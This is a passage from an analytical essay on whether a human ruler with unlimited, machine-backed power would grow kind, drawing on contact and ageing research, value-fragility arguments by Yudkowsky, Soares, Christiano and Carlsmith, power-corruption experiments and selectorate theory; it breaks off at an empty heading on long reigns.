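Paluck, Green and Green describe another trial that bears on the racist ruler with hand-picked friends. In northern Nigeria, the political scientists Scacco and Warren put young Christian and Muslim men into sixteen weeks of computer classes, some mixed and some with only one religion. The mixed classes did not reduce prejudice. Men in them discriminated less than men in the single-religion classes, but this was because the single-religion classes had made men discriminate more than those who took no class. The trial lasted only sixteen weeks, while the optimist's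 case concerns what happens after the thousandth year. Still, it is experimental evidence that spending time only with one's own group can make people worse, at least at first.

### Reading about a person and talking to them

Prejudice research measures feelings about groups, but the optimist's claim that knowledge makes love easier is also about individuals. Two teams of psychologists seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether it holds for them. In *Less Is More*, Norton, Frost and Ariely (2007) gave participants lists of traits that described someone they had never met. People expected to like a person more if they knew more about them, but on average they liked the people with longer lists less. The researchers proposed that a longer list is more likely to contain a trait the reader finds alien, and that once readers find one, they tend to see later traits as further signs of difference.

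Reis and colleagues (2011), in *Familiarity Does Indeed Promote Attraction in Live Interaction*, pointed out that people seldom get to know each other by reading lists. They had strangers talk to each other instead, and the strangers who talked more liked each other more. They also felt that they knew the other person better, grew more at ease and found them more responsive.

The two results are compatible. In a conversation, people adjust to each other, for example by laughing at a joke or changing the subject when the other person is upset, and part of what they come to like is how the other person treats them. Someone reading a list of traits has no such interaction. Strangers in a laboratory also have good reason to be pleasant, so neither experiment provides much evidence about what happens when someone gets to know a person who has wronged them.

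This difference could matter a great deal for a ruler. The machine could supply a complete file on everyone alive, which would give the ruler far more knowledge than any participant in either experiment had, but it would be the kind of knowledge that made people like strangers less. To get the other effect, the ruler would have to sit down and talk with people. Meeting eight billion people for one hour each would take about 900,000 years without sleep. That is just about possible over a million years, but many people would have to wait hundreds of thousands of years for their turn.

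### The divorce objection

Marriage is a longer test of acquaintance than any experiment. The critic who brought up divorce thought it would be much rarer if the optimist were right. He looked briefly for figures on how many divorces are bitter but found none.

Divorce is weaker evidence against the optimist's claim than it looks. People marry when they are about as fond of someone as they will ever be of anyone, so their affection has more room to fall than to rise, even if knowing people better generally makes us fonder of them. Estranged spouses also have a house, savings and children to fight over, which strangers do not. The relevant test is whether people care less about a former spouse than about someone they have never met. A man who can't bear to have dinner with his ex-wife might still drive across the country to see her if she were seriously ill.

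The critic explained failing marriages using reinforcement learning, the theory of how people, animals and machines learn from reward. In this theory, an evening that is worse than expected works like a small punishment, so many dull evenings could add up to dislike.

Under the same theory, though, expectations adjust after each disappointment. Suppose a husband expects an evening worth 10, gets one worth 6, and lowers his expectation by half the difference. The next evening disappoints him by 2, the one after by 1, and by the tenth he hardly notices. For the disappointment to continue, the evenings would have to keep getting worse. If they become dull and then stay equally dull, the theory predicts that the couple will come to expect little from each other, which is sad but different from hatred.

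This partly supports the optimist's reply that nobody would stay stuck in such a rut for a thousand years. But most couples who get out of the rut do so because separating is expensive and painful, which gives them a reason to try. A bored ruler could quickly find a more amusing companion instead. If the ruler's affection cooled each time as the critic describes, the ruler would leave behind a long series of people they used to care about, and what happened to those people would depend on whether the ruler ever thought of them again.

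### Whether older people are kinder

Older people seem to be somewhat more generous on average. *Aging and Altruism* (Sparrow et al., 2021) combined experiments that compared how much younger and older adults would give up for others, and the older adults gave more. Such studies compare different people at one time, so they can't separate the effect of age from the effect of growing up in a different decade. The sums also tend to be small, and older participants may give more because they have more money to spare.

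Studies that follow the same people for years avoid confusing the effects of age with differences between generations. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn and colleagues, 2022) combined many such studies of personality traits, including agreeableness, which questionnaires measure by asking whether a person is warm, trusting and cooperative. Agreeableness is only a rough guide to kindness, since polite people score well on it too. Average agreeableness changed little over adult life. People also tended to keep their place relative to others, and this stability stopped increasing at around age 25, so someone who is colder than most of their friends at thirty will probably still be colder than most of them at sixty.

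Crime changes much more with age. In many countries, offending rises steeply during the teens, peaks in the late teens or early twenties and then falls for the rest of life. The critic who saw kindness as a small target admitted that this seemed to favour the optimist. But he noticed that people also become less idealistic as they age, and suspected that they do less of everything. Seventy-year-olds commit fewer burglaries than twenty-year-olds, but they also rescue fewer people from drowning. If falling energy explains the drop in crime, the drop isn't evidence of growing kindness, and a ruler in perfect health would stay as active as ever.

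Testosterone falls gradually as men age, which may also explain some of the decline in violence. But the ruler can choose their body's age, and the same critic asked whether a man who kept a 25-year-old's body would also keep a 25-year-old's readiness to fight. If so, the ruler might still have a young man's temper after three hundred years of experience.

Death and prison can also make a population gentler on average without changing anyone in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 young men are violent, and that by age sixty 6 of those 10 are dead or in prison while the other 90 men are all alive and free. The violent share of the men at liberty has fallen from 10 per cent to about 4, though none of the violent men has reformed. A single ruler cannot improve in this way, because the change comes from people leaving the group, and no one can arrest a ruler with unlimited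 power.

Other explanations concern what a person stands to lose or gain. An old man who gives money away has fewer years in which he might need it. The ruler has endless years ahead, which would make a cautious person hold on to things, but also can't run out of anything. If older people give more mainly because they can afford to, a ruler should be more generous than anyone else. This may be the best support that research on ageing offers the optimist, although it shows only that people give more easily when they lose less by it. A ruler who gives because there is nothing to lose might stop as soon as the recipients became a nuisance.

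People may also become kinder because they learn. They see what their anger does to their children, or they fall ill and find out who comes to visit. Someone who never aged could learn these things too, and would have much longer to do it. But most of these lessons depend on consequences people cannot escape. A father whose son has stopped speaking to him has to live with that, while a ruler could order the machine to make the son forget the quarrel.

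### A ruler who picks the company

The finding most likely to apply to a ruler is that people come to like those they talk to, since this requires only ordinary conversation and a human mind and doesn't seem to depend on age. The effect of playing on the same side might also apply, if the ruler took up pursuits in which other people could really help. Both effects would make the ruler fonder of the people at court. The evidence that such fondness extends to strangers is much weaker, and it comes mainly from surveys rather than from experiments with safeguards against selective reporting.

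The fall in crime with age is a poor guide to how the ruler would behave, because many of its likely causes would not affect an ageless and untouchable person. It is harder to judge how well findings about generosity in old age apply, because wealth would make a ruler more generous but an endless future might make them less so.

In the contact experiments, the participants did not choose whom they met. Mousa told the footballers that each team would get three extra players, who might or might not be Christian, and then chose at random which teams got Muslims. Nobody makes such choices for a ruler, but a ruler could order the machine to seat a random stranger at dinner every evening and to ignore any later request to stop. A ruler who was already curious about people might well give that order. But Pettigrew and Tropp cite research which found that prejudiced people tend to avoid the groups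 they dislike, so the rulers who most needed this contact would probably be the least likely to arrange it.

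## The argument that good values are a small target

The critic told the optimist that his conjecture sounded like wishful thinking. He argued that good is a narrow target among all the possibilities open to a person. Someone who keeps missing it now would be even less likely to hit it as God-emperor, because he would have many more possibilities to choose from. The critic added that the optimist could be right only if kindness were the only stable end point of human psychology, or of whatever psychology came after it.

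He put all this very briefly. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. Out of everything a person could choose or turn into, only a small part is good.
2. Some people miss that part now, with the few options they have.
3. Unlimited power gives them vastly more options, nearly all of them outside the good part.
4. Someone who already misses a target will miss it more often as the space around it grows.
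5. So a person who isn't good now is even less likely to be good as ruler.

The conclusion applies only to people whose values already miss the target, so it leaves open what power would do to someone kind. "Possibilities" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the minds a ruler might come to have or the worlds a ruler might make. Kind worlds could be quite varied even if kind minds are very rare, because one kind mind could choose among thousands of such worlds.

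The optimist replied that he seriously questioned whether the target was narrow for humans. People who think it is narrow have mostly written about machines and aliens, so it matters how much of their reasoning applies to humans.

### Why a small error might ruin everything

In *Value is Fragile*, the best-known defence of the view that good values are a small target, Yudkowsky argued that people value many things at once, and that losing just one of them can be enough to make the future worthless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith goes through Yudkowsky's examples in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), an essay on how far this reasoning extends. Without boredom, people might spend eternity replaying one perfect experience. If they stopped caring about contact with reality, they might all enter machines that feed them pleasant illusions. If they stopped valuing consciousness, the future could fill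 with thriving creatures that feel nothing.

Each example removes a whole part of what people care about, which is a big change even though it takes few words to describe. Carlsmith credits the AI researcher Katja Grace with the point that these are rather specific ways of being "slightly different". For example, a woman who gets bored half as easily as her sister does not want to relive one afternoon forever. But Yudkowsky has sometimes claimed more than his examples show. He imagined an exact, thousand-byte description of worthwhile happiness, and expected that even a few random changes to the text would make an AI following it produce much less of value.

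The nearest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen is called "extremal Goodhart". It is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Suppose a ruler wants contented subjects and judges this by how few of them complain. If the choice is between a tax cut and a new hospital, fewer complaints probably do mean happier people. But if the ruler can choose anything at all, the fewest complaints come from a population that cannot speak. Fewer complaints meant more contentment only among the options the ruler started with. Far beyond those options, a top score gives no information about real worth, so one should expect a world about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which would almost certainly have nobody in it.

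Carlsmith does not think this is airtight. Somebody still has to show when the measure and the real goal come apart, and why.

### What human kindness is made of

A human ruler starts with human values, so their fragility is a threat only if the ruler could lose them or never had some of them. That depends partly on how people become kind. Nate Soares (2022), a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses this in *Niceness is unnatural* because some people hope that an AI would become kind much as humans did if it were trained among other agents and rewarded for treating them well. Soares thinks it wouldn't.

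He supposes that kindness spread among our ancestors because kind people found allies more easily and so had more children. Other traits could also have attracted allies, such as a long record of honesty or a mind that others find easy to read. Kindness also varies among people, who differ in how far they take on another person's goals, how long their patience lasts, which kinds of cheating anger them, and what turns tolerance into friendship. A mind very different from ours in these respects might do nothing that humans would recognise as nice.

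Empathy may depend on a shortcut. Human brains work alike, so a brain can use the same machinery to picture itself and others, and imagining someone else's pain then hurts a little. A mind that worked differently would not have this shortcut. Finally, Soares expects that a mind which looks for conflicts within itself will resolve them in ways that depend on small details. If it noticed that it was kind only to people it could see, it might extend that kindness to everyone else or stop being kind altogether.

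Most of this argument doesn't apply to a human ruler, who grew from a human genome and already has whatever makes other people's pain unpleasant. It would apply if rulers rebuilt their own minds, because they might remove details that their kindness depended on. People today also differ in these details, for example in how long they stay patient with a brother who doesn't repay a loan.

The people Soares was answering made a fair point about evolution when they said that sociopaths have not taken over the human species because people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care. That check would not restrain a ruler, whom nobody can refuse to deal with. But kind people aren't kind for the reason kindness evolved. A ruler who needs no allies could still be fond of people, just as people who never want children still fall in love.

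Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, commented on Soares's related post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* to dispute the idea that kindness is a fluke of human history. By kindness he meant caring a little about what weaker creatures actually want, enough to go to trivial trouble for them but not to make big sacrifices. People have some of this even toward cows. He thought humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the wishes of whatever weak creatures exist. Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and they turned out kind in this sense, so he saw little reason to think the trait is extremely rare.

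Yudkowsky listed about ten accidents that helped to make humans kind, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand one another. Christiano thought that such a list makes kindness look more common. If each accident adds some kindness, a species that missed a few would probably get some from the rest, or from accidents of its own. This is right if each accident can add kindness without the others, but not if kindness needs all of them together. Suppose each independently has a 50% chance of happening. If any one is enough, 1,023 species out of 1,024 will have some kindness. If all ten are necessary, one in 1,024 will. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth from observing a single species.

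A small amount of kindness matters more in a ruler than in anyone else, because the ruler has so much to give. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, so a millionth of its output would be about 20 million times our current use. A ruler who controlled the Sun and set aside that millionth for other people could make all of them rich.

Christiano's figure is for humanity as a whole, though, and a single ruler might be far from it. If one person in a thousand would give away a thousandth of what they had and everyone else nothing, humanity would still give a millionth overall, but 999 out of 1,000 possible rulers would give nothing. Soares also doubted that humans are kind in quite Christiano's sense. He guessed that people who met a young alien species would teach it the meaning of friendship before they would grant its wishes. A generous ruler with firm ideas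 about what people should become might treat them the same way.

### Whether human hearts point the same way

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky argued from genetics that all people probably have nearly the same mental equipment. A complicated instinct depends on many genes working together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. Suppose an instinct needs six genes, each carried by one person in ten. Only one person in a million has all six, and that person's children will probably lose part of the set. Evolution can't build much on such a rare combination, so each gene has to become nearly universal before others that depend on it can spread. People can therefore differ in many small ways, but nobody is born with a complex motive that the rest of humanity lacks.

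If this is right, the human ruler's basic equipment includes the parts that kindness is made of. But the reasoning limits what a person can have beyond this common equipment much more than it limits what they can lack. The instinct needs six working genes, and one faulty gene may be enough to break it, so some people may well be born without a part of kindness. The common equipment, which Genghis Khan presumably had in full, also includes whatever makes people jealous, vengeful and fond of being obeyed.

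Carlsmith doubts that being built alike is enough. The usual warning about extreme optimisation doesn't specify how different two sets of values must be before it applies, so he asks why it should apply to machines but not to other humans. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups have the same kind of brain, think in similar ways and read the same blogs. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it to prevent suffering.

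Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likened moral systems to train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. People learned their morals on the shared stretch, where everyone agrees that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. A ruler with unlimited power would be the first person able to follow a moral system to its extremes, where it diverges from the others.

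Some of Carlsmith's friends already hold values that Yudkowsky considers ruinous. They would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with happy lives inside illusion machines. Many other people mainly want good things for themselves and their families. Even two egoists with identical minds want different things, because each wants everything for themselves. Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient hypothesis that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough.

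If every small difference in values ruins the future, nobody should trust anyone else with power, or even trust themselves next week, since reading a book might have changed their values slightly by then. Carlsmith does not hold this view, and thinks a great many humans would do far better with the universe than a machine that wanted only paperclips. His argument can lead in either direction. People who are sure that small differences ruin the future should fear almost any human ruler, but if they are confident that their sister would leave a decent world, they have some reason to think small differences often don't ruin it.

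Divergence also matters less if the ruler has kindness and not just a theory of the good. Suppose one kind ruler loves monasteries and another loves football. They would build different worlds, but if the monks were miserable, the first ruler would want to know and would let them leave. The negative utilitarian who empties the universe follows a formula, and nothing its inhabitants say about their lives would change the result. A kind ruler keeps learning from the people they try to help, as long as those people still exist and the ruler hasn't altered what they want.

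### Three choosers

Having more options doesn't necessarily make a person worse at finding good ones, even if good ones are rare. Suppose someone must choose among 100 options, 10 of them good. Power then expands the list to 10,000, but none of the new options is good, which makes the choice as hard as the critic supposes.

A person who picks at random has a 10 per cent chance of a good result from the short list and a 0.1 per cent chance from the long one. The critic's reasoning applies fully to this person.

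A person who wants a good result, and can tell which options are good, will succeed with either list. The longer one only takes more searching, which the ruler has a machine to do. The extra searching could be a serious obstacle for someone working alone, who might have time to examine only 100 of the 10,000 options and would then have about a 10 per cent chance of finding a good one.

The ruler who counts complaints aims at something close to the good. Suppose this ruler's measure ranks every good option above nearly every bad one, but one bad option in a thousand scores higher still through a flaw in the measure, for example because people who lose the power of speech can't complain. The short list has 90 bad options, so there is a 91 per cent chance that none of them outscores the good ones and the ruler picks a good one. The long list has 9,990 bad options, about ten of which will outscore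 the good ones, and the chance that none does is roughly 1 in 22,000. With the short list, this ruler does nearly as well as the good chooser, but with the long list the ruler is about twenty times less likely to pick a good option than someone choosing blindly.

| Chooser | Chance of a good result, 100 options | Chance of a good result, 10,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 10% | 0.1% |
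| Wants the good and can recognise it | 100% | 100% |
| Follows a slightly wrong measure | 91% | about 0.005% |

The chance falls in the last row only because the ruler searches the whole list. A ruler who kept to the original 100 options would still have a 91 per cent chance, however long the list became. A speaker in *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether good is a natural concept, recommends similar caution. He thinks nobody has yet discovered what goodness is in general, and that people should stay close to their regular experience when they reason about it.

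It also matters whether the ruler cares about the measure itself or only uses it as a guide. A ruler who had come to care only about silence would be pleased to find the subjects mute, while one who took silence as a sign of contentment would be appalled, and would reverse the order that made them mute if that were still possible.

Power would make things worse if the ruler didn't care which options were good. It would also make things worse if the ruler pursued something that only resembled the good, took it much further than anyone had before, and then either didn't look at the result or didn't mind it. A person's failures today don't show that they would rule in either of these ways. A father who can't afford his daughter's medicine lacks options, and a king who lets a province starve because his officials lie about the harvest lacks accurate information. Unlimited power and an honest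 machine would solve both problems. The critic's argument applies to people who would still fail to do good with every resource and all the facts, and the optimist asked whether there are many such people.

The example is also biased against power because it assumes that none of the new options is good. The ruler could abolish malaria by giving an order, which nobody can do today. If a tenth of the new options were good, even the person who picks at random would do no worse than before.

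### How good the world has to be

The number of good options also depends on the standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that the target is small, but their standard is very high. They compare every outcome with the best feasible future, meaning one better than 99.99 per cent of the ways things might go. A near-best future, or "eutopia", has at least 90 per cent of the best feasible future's value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least half.

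They define these percentages with gambles. If an even chance between eutopia and early extinction would be better than getting some future for certain, that future is worth less than half as much as eutopia.

To show how demanding this is, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" that they think could still lose most of the value available. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Most people would call this a triumph, and a ruler who brought it about would have left a kind world. But it might be far too small, since a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times more than a flourishing solar system. Its people might own conscious computer programs whose lives were much worse than they could have been. Or they might have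 built their lives around knowledge and friendship when only pleasure mattered, or the other way round.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating a future's value as the product of many factors. Suppose a future scores 90 per cent on each of ten factors. The product is about 35 per cent, so the future is not even mostly great. Averaging the scores would instead give 90 per cent, which would count as near-best. Multiplying makes sense for factors that are worth little without each other, such as the number of people and how well each of them lives. It is harder to see why a world's fairness should count for less because the world is slightly uglier.

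If they are right, a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction would be better than many futures that seem wonderful, even if one of those were guaranteed. They admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. Someone who would turn down the gamble is probably using a lower standard, which more futures would meet.

The optimist worried only about rulers leaving a world worse than nothing, which is one of the lowest possible standards. He could be right that hardly any ruler would fall below it, and Moorhouse and MacAskill could also be right that hardly any would get near the best outcome. Kindness is a higher standard than his but a lower one than theirs, because a ruler can be kind without working out the ideal number of people in the galaxy.

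A ruler could miss even this middle standard through honest error. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. These wrongs came from the moral beliefs of the time, not from scarcity, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong. A warm-hearted slave-owner who became ruler might treat his slaves gently for centuries without thinking of freeing them.

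Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the companion essay, compares reaching a great future to inventing powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for flight. Engineers also learn quickly when they have got it wrong, because the plane doesn't fly. Yudkowsky, quoted by Carlsmith, thinks values get no such correction. Reality "hits back" at a false belief, but a person can hold bad values for ever without making a wrong prediction. Most people get some correction from others, who complain, leave or refuse to help, but a ruler might never hear from them.

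### Whether kindness has to be the only attractor

The optimist's claim is about almost everyone, so he needs kindness to be a stable end point that people reach from most starting points. He doesn't need it to be the only stable end point, which is what the critic demanded. The critic later granted part of this, saying that if humans inevitably become kind given enough time, making someone God-emperor would probably turn out well in the long run, provided they didn't make a mistake they couldn't repair.

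That exception could decide the outcome. Suppose 99 rulers out of 100 start within the basin of kindness, and each century each of them has a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing something that carries them into an absorbing state, which nobody ever leaves. After a million years, only about one ruler in 150 is still kind, although the basin was very wide. If kindness were the absorbing state instead, and unkind rulers had the same chance of entering it each century, nearly all of those who started outside the basin would be kind by then.

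So the critic needs only one state that a ruler can enter but never leave, and a steady chance of entering it. In his two examples of such a state, one ruler has withdrawn into artificial pleasure, and another has removed their own empathy and then has no reason to restore it. The optimist needs kindness to be very hard to leave, even for someone who has just gained unlimited power.

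## What power does to kindness

Whether a kind person would stay kind after gaining unlimited power depends partly on what power does to people. There are at least four explanations for why powerful people have often behaved badly. They can all be true at once, but they imply different things about how a ruler whom nobody can depose would behave.

Power may change people, so that a decent official slowly becomes a bully. Or it may remove restraints, so that an official who was always a bully no longer has a boss to stop him. Cruel people may also want power more than others do, or be better at winning it. Finally, keeping power may require cruelty, so that even a gentle person in the same position would have to be cruel or lose it.

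| Why powerful people are cruel | What to expect of a ruler nobody can depose |
|---|---|
| Power changes them | Even a kind person gets worse |
| Power frees what was already there | Kind people act more kindly and cruel people more cruelly |
| Cruel people seek power or win it | It depends on how the ruler was chosen, and a lottery would avoid the problem |
| Keeping power requires cruelty | The cruelty loses its purpose and may stop |

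The life of a single tyrant rarely shows which explanation is right. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes how Stalin turned on old comrades, gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Perhaps he had always wanted to do such things, came to want them once he was in office, or thought terror was the only way to stay alive.

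### Giving ordinary people a little power

Experimenters can rule out selection by assigning power at random. Kipnis did this in *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), where 28 students each managed four workers in a simulated company. Half the managers could raise or cut pay, transfer workers or fire them, while the others could only persuade. The workers were fictional, and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance so that every manager received the same work. The managers with power tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of the workers' output and preferred to keep their distance from them. They also tended to believe that the workers made an effort because of the manager's power, not because the workers wanted to do well.

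A manager who thinks he causes everything his staff achieve has little reason to respect them for it. Kipnis's managers were mistaken in thinking this, but a ruler whose machine can arrange anyone's behaviour might often be right, so the problem could be serious for him.

A well-known experiment suggested that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's side, but the result failed to replicate. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. A third of those who had written about having power drew it so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others. Ebersole and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 3* (2016) with more than 2,500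 students from 20 university participant pools, and found essentially no difference.

The failed replication doesn't show that power has no effect on how people see others. Remembering an afternoon in charge of a school play doesn't give anyone power, so the exercise may have been too weak. That possible weakness also casts some doubt on other experiments that used the exercise. One is *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others* (2014), in which Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi had 45 people write about power and then watch a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball. People's own motor systems usually respond a little when they watch someone else move. Using magnetic pulses to stimulate the brain, the researchers measured a weaker response in those who had written about having power. Even if this result is correct, a weaker motor response to a stranger's movements doesn't necessarily mean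 caring less about the stranger.

*Power, Distress, and Compassion* (2008), by van Kleef and colleagues, is closer to the subject because it measured reactions to real suffering. They put 118 students into pairs of strangers, who told each other about events that had caused them great pain. Students who generally felt powerful in their relationships responded with less distress and less compassion. Less distress might not matter, since people can be kind without sharing another person's distress, but less compassion probably does. But the researchers measured the students' sense of power instead of assigning it, so power may not have caused the difference. People who are little moved by others may feel powerful because others find them hard to influence.

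If power frees people to act on the character they already have, it should widen the gap between how good and bad people behave. DeCelles and colleagues found this pattern in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). They measured how important being moral was to 102 students' view of themselves, then had them write about either power or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to 10 points from a shared pool of 500. More points gave a better chance in a $100 lottery, but if the students together took too many, the lottery would be cancelled. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, regardless of how much they cared about being moral. Among those who wrote about power, students who cared little took about 7.5 and those who cared a lot took about 5.5.

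This would be good news about a ruler who was kind to begin with, but it relies on the same writing exercise, with about 25 students in each group. Bendahan and colleagues got less reassuring results in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), where they gave people real authority over other people's money. Leaders decided what they and their followers would earn, and could pay themselves more by accepting a smaller total for the group. In an experiment with 478 participants, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers or more options to choose from. In another experiment, with 240 participants, leaders made decisions repeatedly. Honest people made fewer selfish decisions at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

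Bendahan and colleagues' experiments are probably the best guide of these, because the samples were larger and the leaders' choices cost other people actual money. They suggest that power can make even fairly honest people worse. But they measured greed, since the leaders harmed their followers in order to earn more, and a ruler who already has everything would gain nothing this way. Testing whether power makes people crueler would require an experiment in which leaders could hurt their followers for no reward, ideally over years. Together, these results give more reason to expect a ruler who stops paying attention to people than one who enjoys hurting them.

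### Who gets to the top

Althaus and Baumann argue that bad character often comes before power. They focus on four overlapping traits that psychologists call the "Dark Tetrad". Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own ends, narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance, psychopaths are callous and feel little guilt, and sadists enjoy causing pain. Mild versions of these traits are common, but Althaus and Baumann worry about the few people who have at least some of them very strongly, and cite research suggesting that such people may be over-represented among business, military and political leaders. Narcissists and Machiavellian people tend to crave power and fame, and their traits may also help them get both. Althaus and Baumann also cite evidence that dark traits are fairly stable over a lifetime. If so, a ruler who came to power with them would not soon lose them.

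The figures are uncertain. Fortune (2021) published a researcher's claim that 12 per cent of senior corporate leaders show a range of psychopathic traits, but even if this is right, the other 88 per cent do not. Most studies of psychopaths have used prisoners, who are probably a poor guide to psychopaths patient enough to run a country. Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may notice signs of a bad personality mainly in dictators who did great harm, and also list autocrats who did relatively well with their power, including Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew.

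Commenters on the forum LessWrong have argued about whether cruelty itself helps someone rise to power. One thought that monsters must be over-represented at the top, because ambitious people often have to choose between hurting someone and missing an opportunity. Another replied that this shows an advantage only for people who are *willing* to hurt others, not for those who enjoy it. Baseball players have to run, but the people who most love running don't necessarily become the best players, since they might neglect their batting or take up a different sport.

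The first commenter's side answered that people who enjoy running will at least do more of it. In a struggle for one job, a person who wants the job and also wants to see the rival suffer has more to gain from winning, and so will try harder. But someone who puts more effort into each fight than winning is worth may have little left for the next one. The sceptic also expected sadists to get a bad reputation and to be worse at cooperating, both of which matter in a career that depends on allies. He agreed, though, that sadists might seek out powerful positions as an outlet for cruelty.

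A small advantage or disadvantage could matter a great deal over a long career. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 people at the bottom of a hierarchy enjoys cruelty and that reaching the top takes ten promotions. If enjoying cruelty makes a person one and a half times as likely to win each promotion, about 37 per cent of those at the top will enjoy it. If it makes them four-fifths as likely, about 1 in 900 will. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer could differ from place to place. Althaus and Baumann point out that people who are reluctant to murder are at a considerable disadvantage where rivals murder each other.

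Oliver Habryka, who wrote *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, thinks that the struggle for power selects mostly for competence. He guessed that Putin is at about the 90th percentile of adults for evil. A commenter on the essay objected that competence and evil are hard to separate in people who seek power, because getting to the top means being good at stopping rivals from organising. In this commenter's view, Stalin's paranoia protected him from a palace coup. Another commenter pointed out that anyone with great power will hurt some people and fail to help many more. This weighs on ordinary people, and some avoid power because of it, but it doesn't deter those who don't mind.

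The case for selection is much stronger for callousness than for sadism. *What is malevolence?*, a later post, includes both by defining malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or fail to value it. But callousness and sadism could lead to very different worlds. A callous ruler with no more rivals to push aside might leave people alone, whereas a sadist would still have a reason to make them suffer.

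### Cruelty as the price of power

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith give little weight to character. In *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), they argue that every leader depends on a group of supporters who could bring the leader down by switching sides, and that the size of this group largely determines how the leader treats everyone else.

A government with a billion dollars to reward its supporters can pay each of them $10 million if it depends on 100 generals and officials. If it depends on 10 million voters, it can pay each of them only $100, and they would probably get more out of new roads and hospitals. A dictator who took the generals' money to build hospitals would give them a reason to back a rival who promised to return it. The dictator also has to keep potential challengers weak and the rest of the population too frightened or disorganised to revolt.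 A well-meaning dictator would face the same pressures.

Bueno de Mesquita applied this reasoning to one man in *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (2007). In Belgium, Leopold was a constitutional king who needed broad support, and the country made considerable progress during his reign. In the Congo, which he owned personally, he depended on a small number of agents and soldiers, who took hostages and mutilated people to force them to collect rubber. His character was the same in both places, so it can't explain the difference.

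Habryka concludes that a ruler with nothing to fear would behave very differently from the same person in office today. He doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or getting rid of disloyal generals for their own sake. Putin probably does enjoy admiration, but he can get it without making his admirers suffer. If this is right, an obedient machine that made the ruler safe would remove most of the reasons for cruelty.

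Unlimited power would also remove most of the reasons for treating people well. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory, leaders build hospitals and crush rivals for the same reason, to stay in office. A ruler who needed no supporters would not have to do either. One commenter on Habryka's essay made a similar point about labour. Even dictators need most of their subjects to be able to work, which is partly why people are worth feeding and educating. If AI did all the work, a ruler with no compassion would have no reason to keep anyone alive. The commenter did not expect Putin to let ethnic Russians starve, because Putin probably cares about them at least slightly, but would not say the same of every world leader.

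Leopold's case is therefore less comforting than it first seems. The people of the Congo had no way to remove him, and he treated them far worse than the Belgians, who could limit what he did. He was cruel to them for money, not to stay in power. A ruler with unlimited power would not need rubber and so would not have this motive, but the Congo still shows how little protection people have when a ruler doesn't depend on their consent.

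Another reply to Habryka is that people can come to value for its own sake what they first did as a means to something else. A man who has crushed rivals for twenty years may have come to admire ruthlessness and see himself as someone who never forgives. One commenter thought that many people acquire values this way and would defend them if challenged. Thane Ruthenis, who also replied to the essay, thinks that plenty of people simply enjoy power over others, and that some get a thrill from terrorising them that admiration would not replace. Habryka expects careful reflection to remove values that people picked up by accident, but a ruler might never reflect on them.

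Habits often fade once they stop being useful, and the ruler has plenty of time to lose them. Suspicion may be an exception, because acting on it destroys the evidence against it. A ruler who executes a courtier for plotting never finds out whether the courtier would have stayed loyal. The ruler could learn from the machine that there was no plot, but only if willing to ask and to believe the answer.

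Another commenter argued from history that Stalin and the Kim family in North Korea became more brutal and stranger once nobody could check them. If they had been cruel only to survive, one would expect them to relax as they became safer. This is some evidence against Habryka's view, but it isn't very strong, because a dictator who has destroyed all organised opposition may still feel unsafe. Stalin had far more power in 1950 than in 1925, but he may not have felt any safer. People who fear a dictator hide their disloyalty, so he can't tell who is loyal, a problem the political economist Ronald Wintrobe called the "dictator's dilemma".

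### Long reigns and inherited thrones

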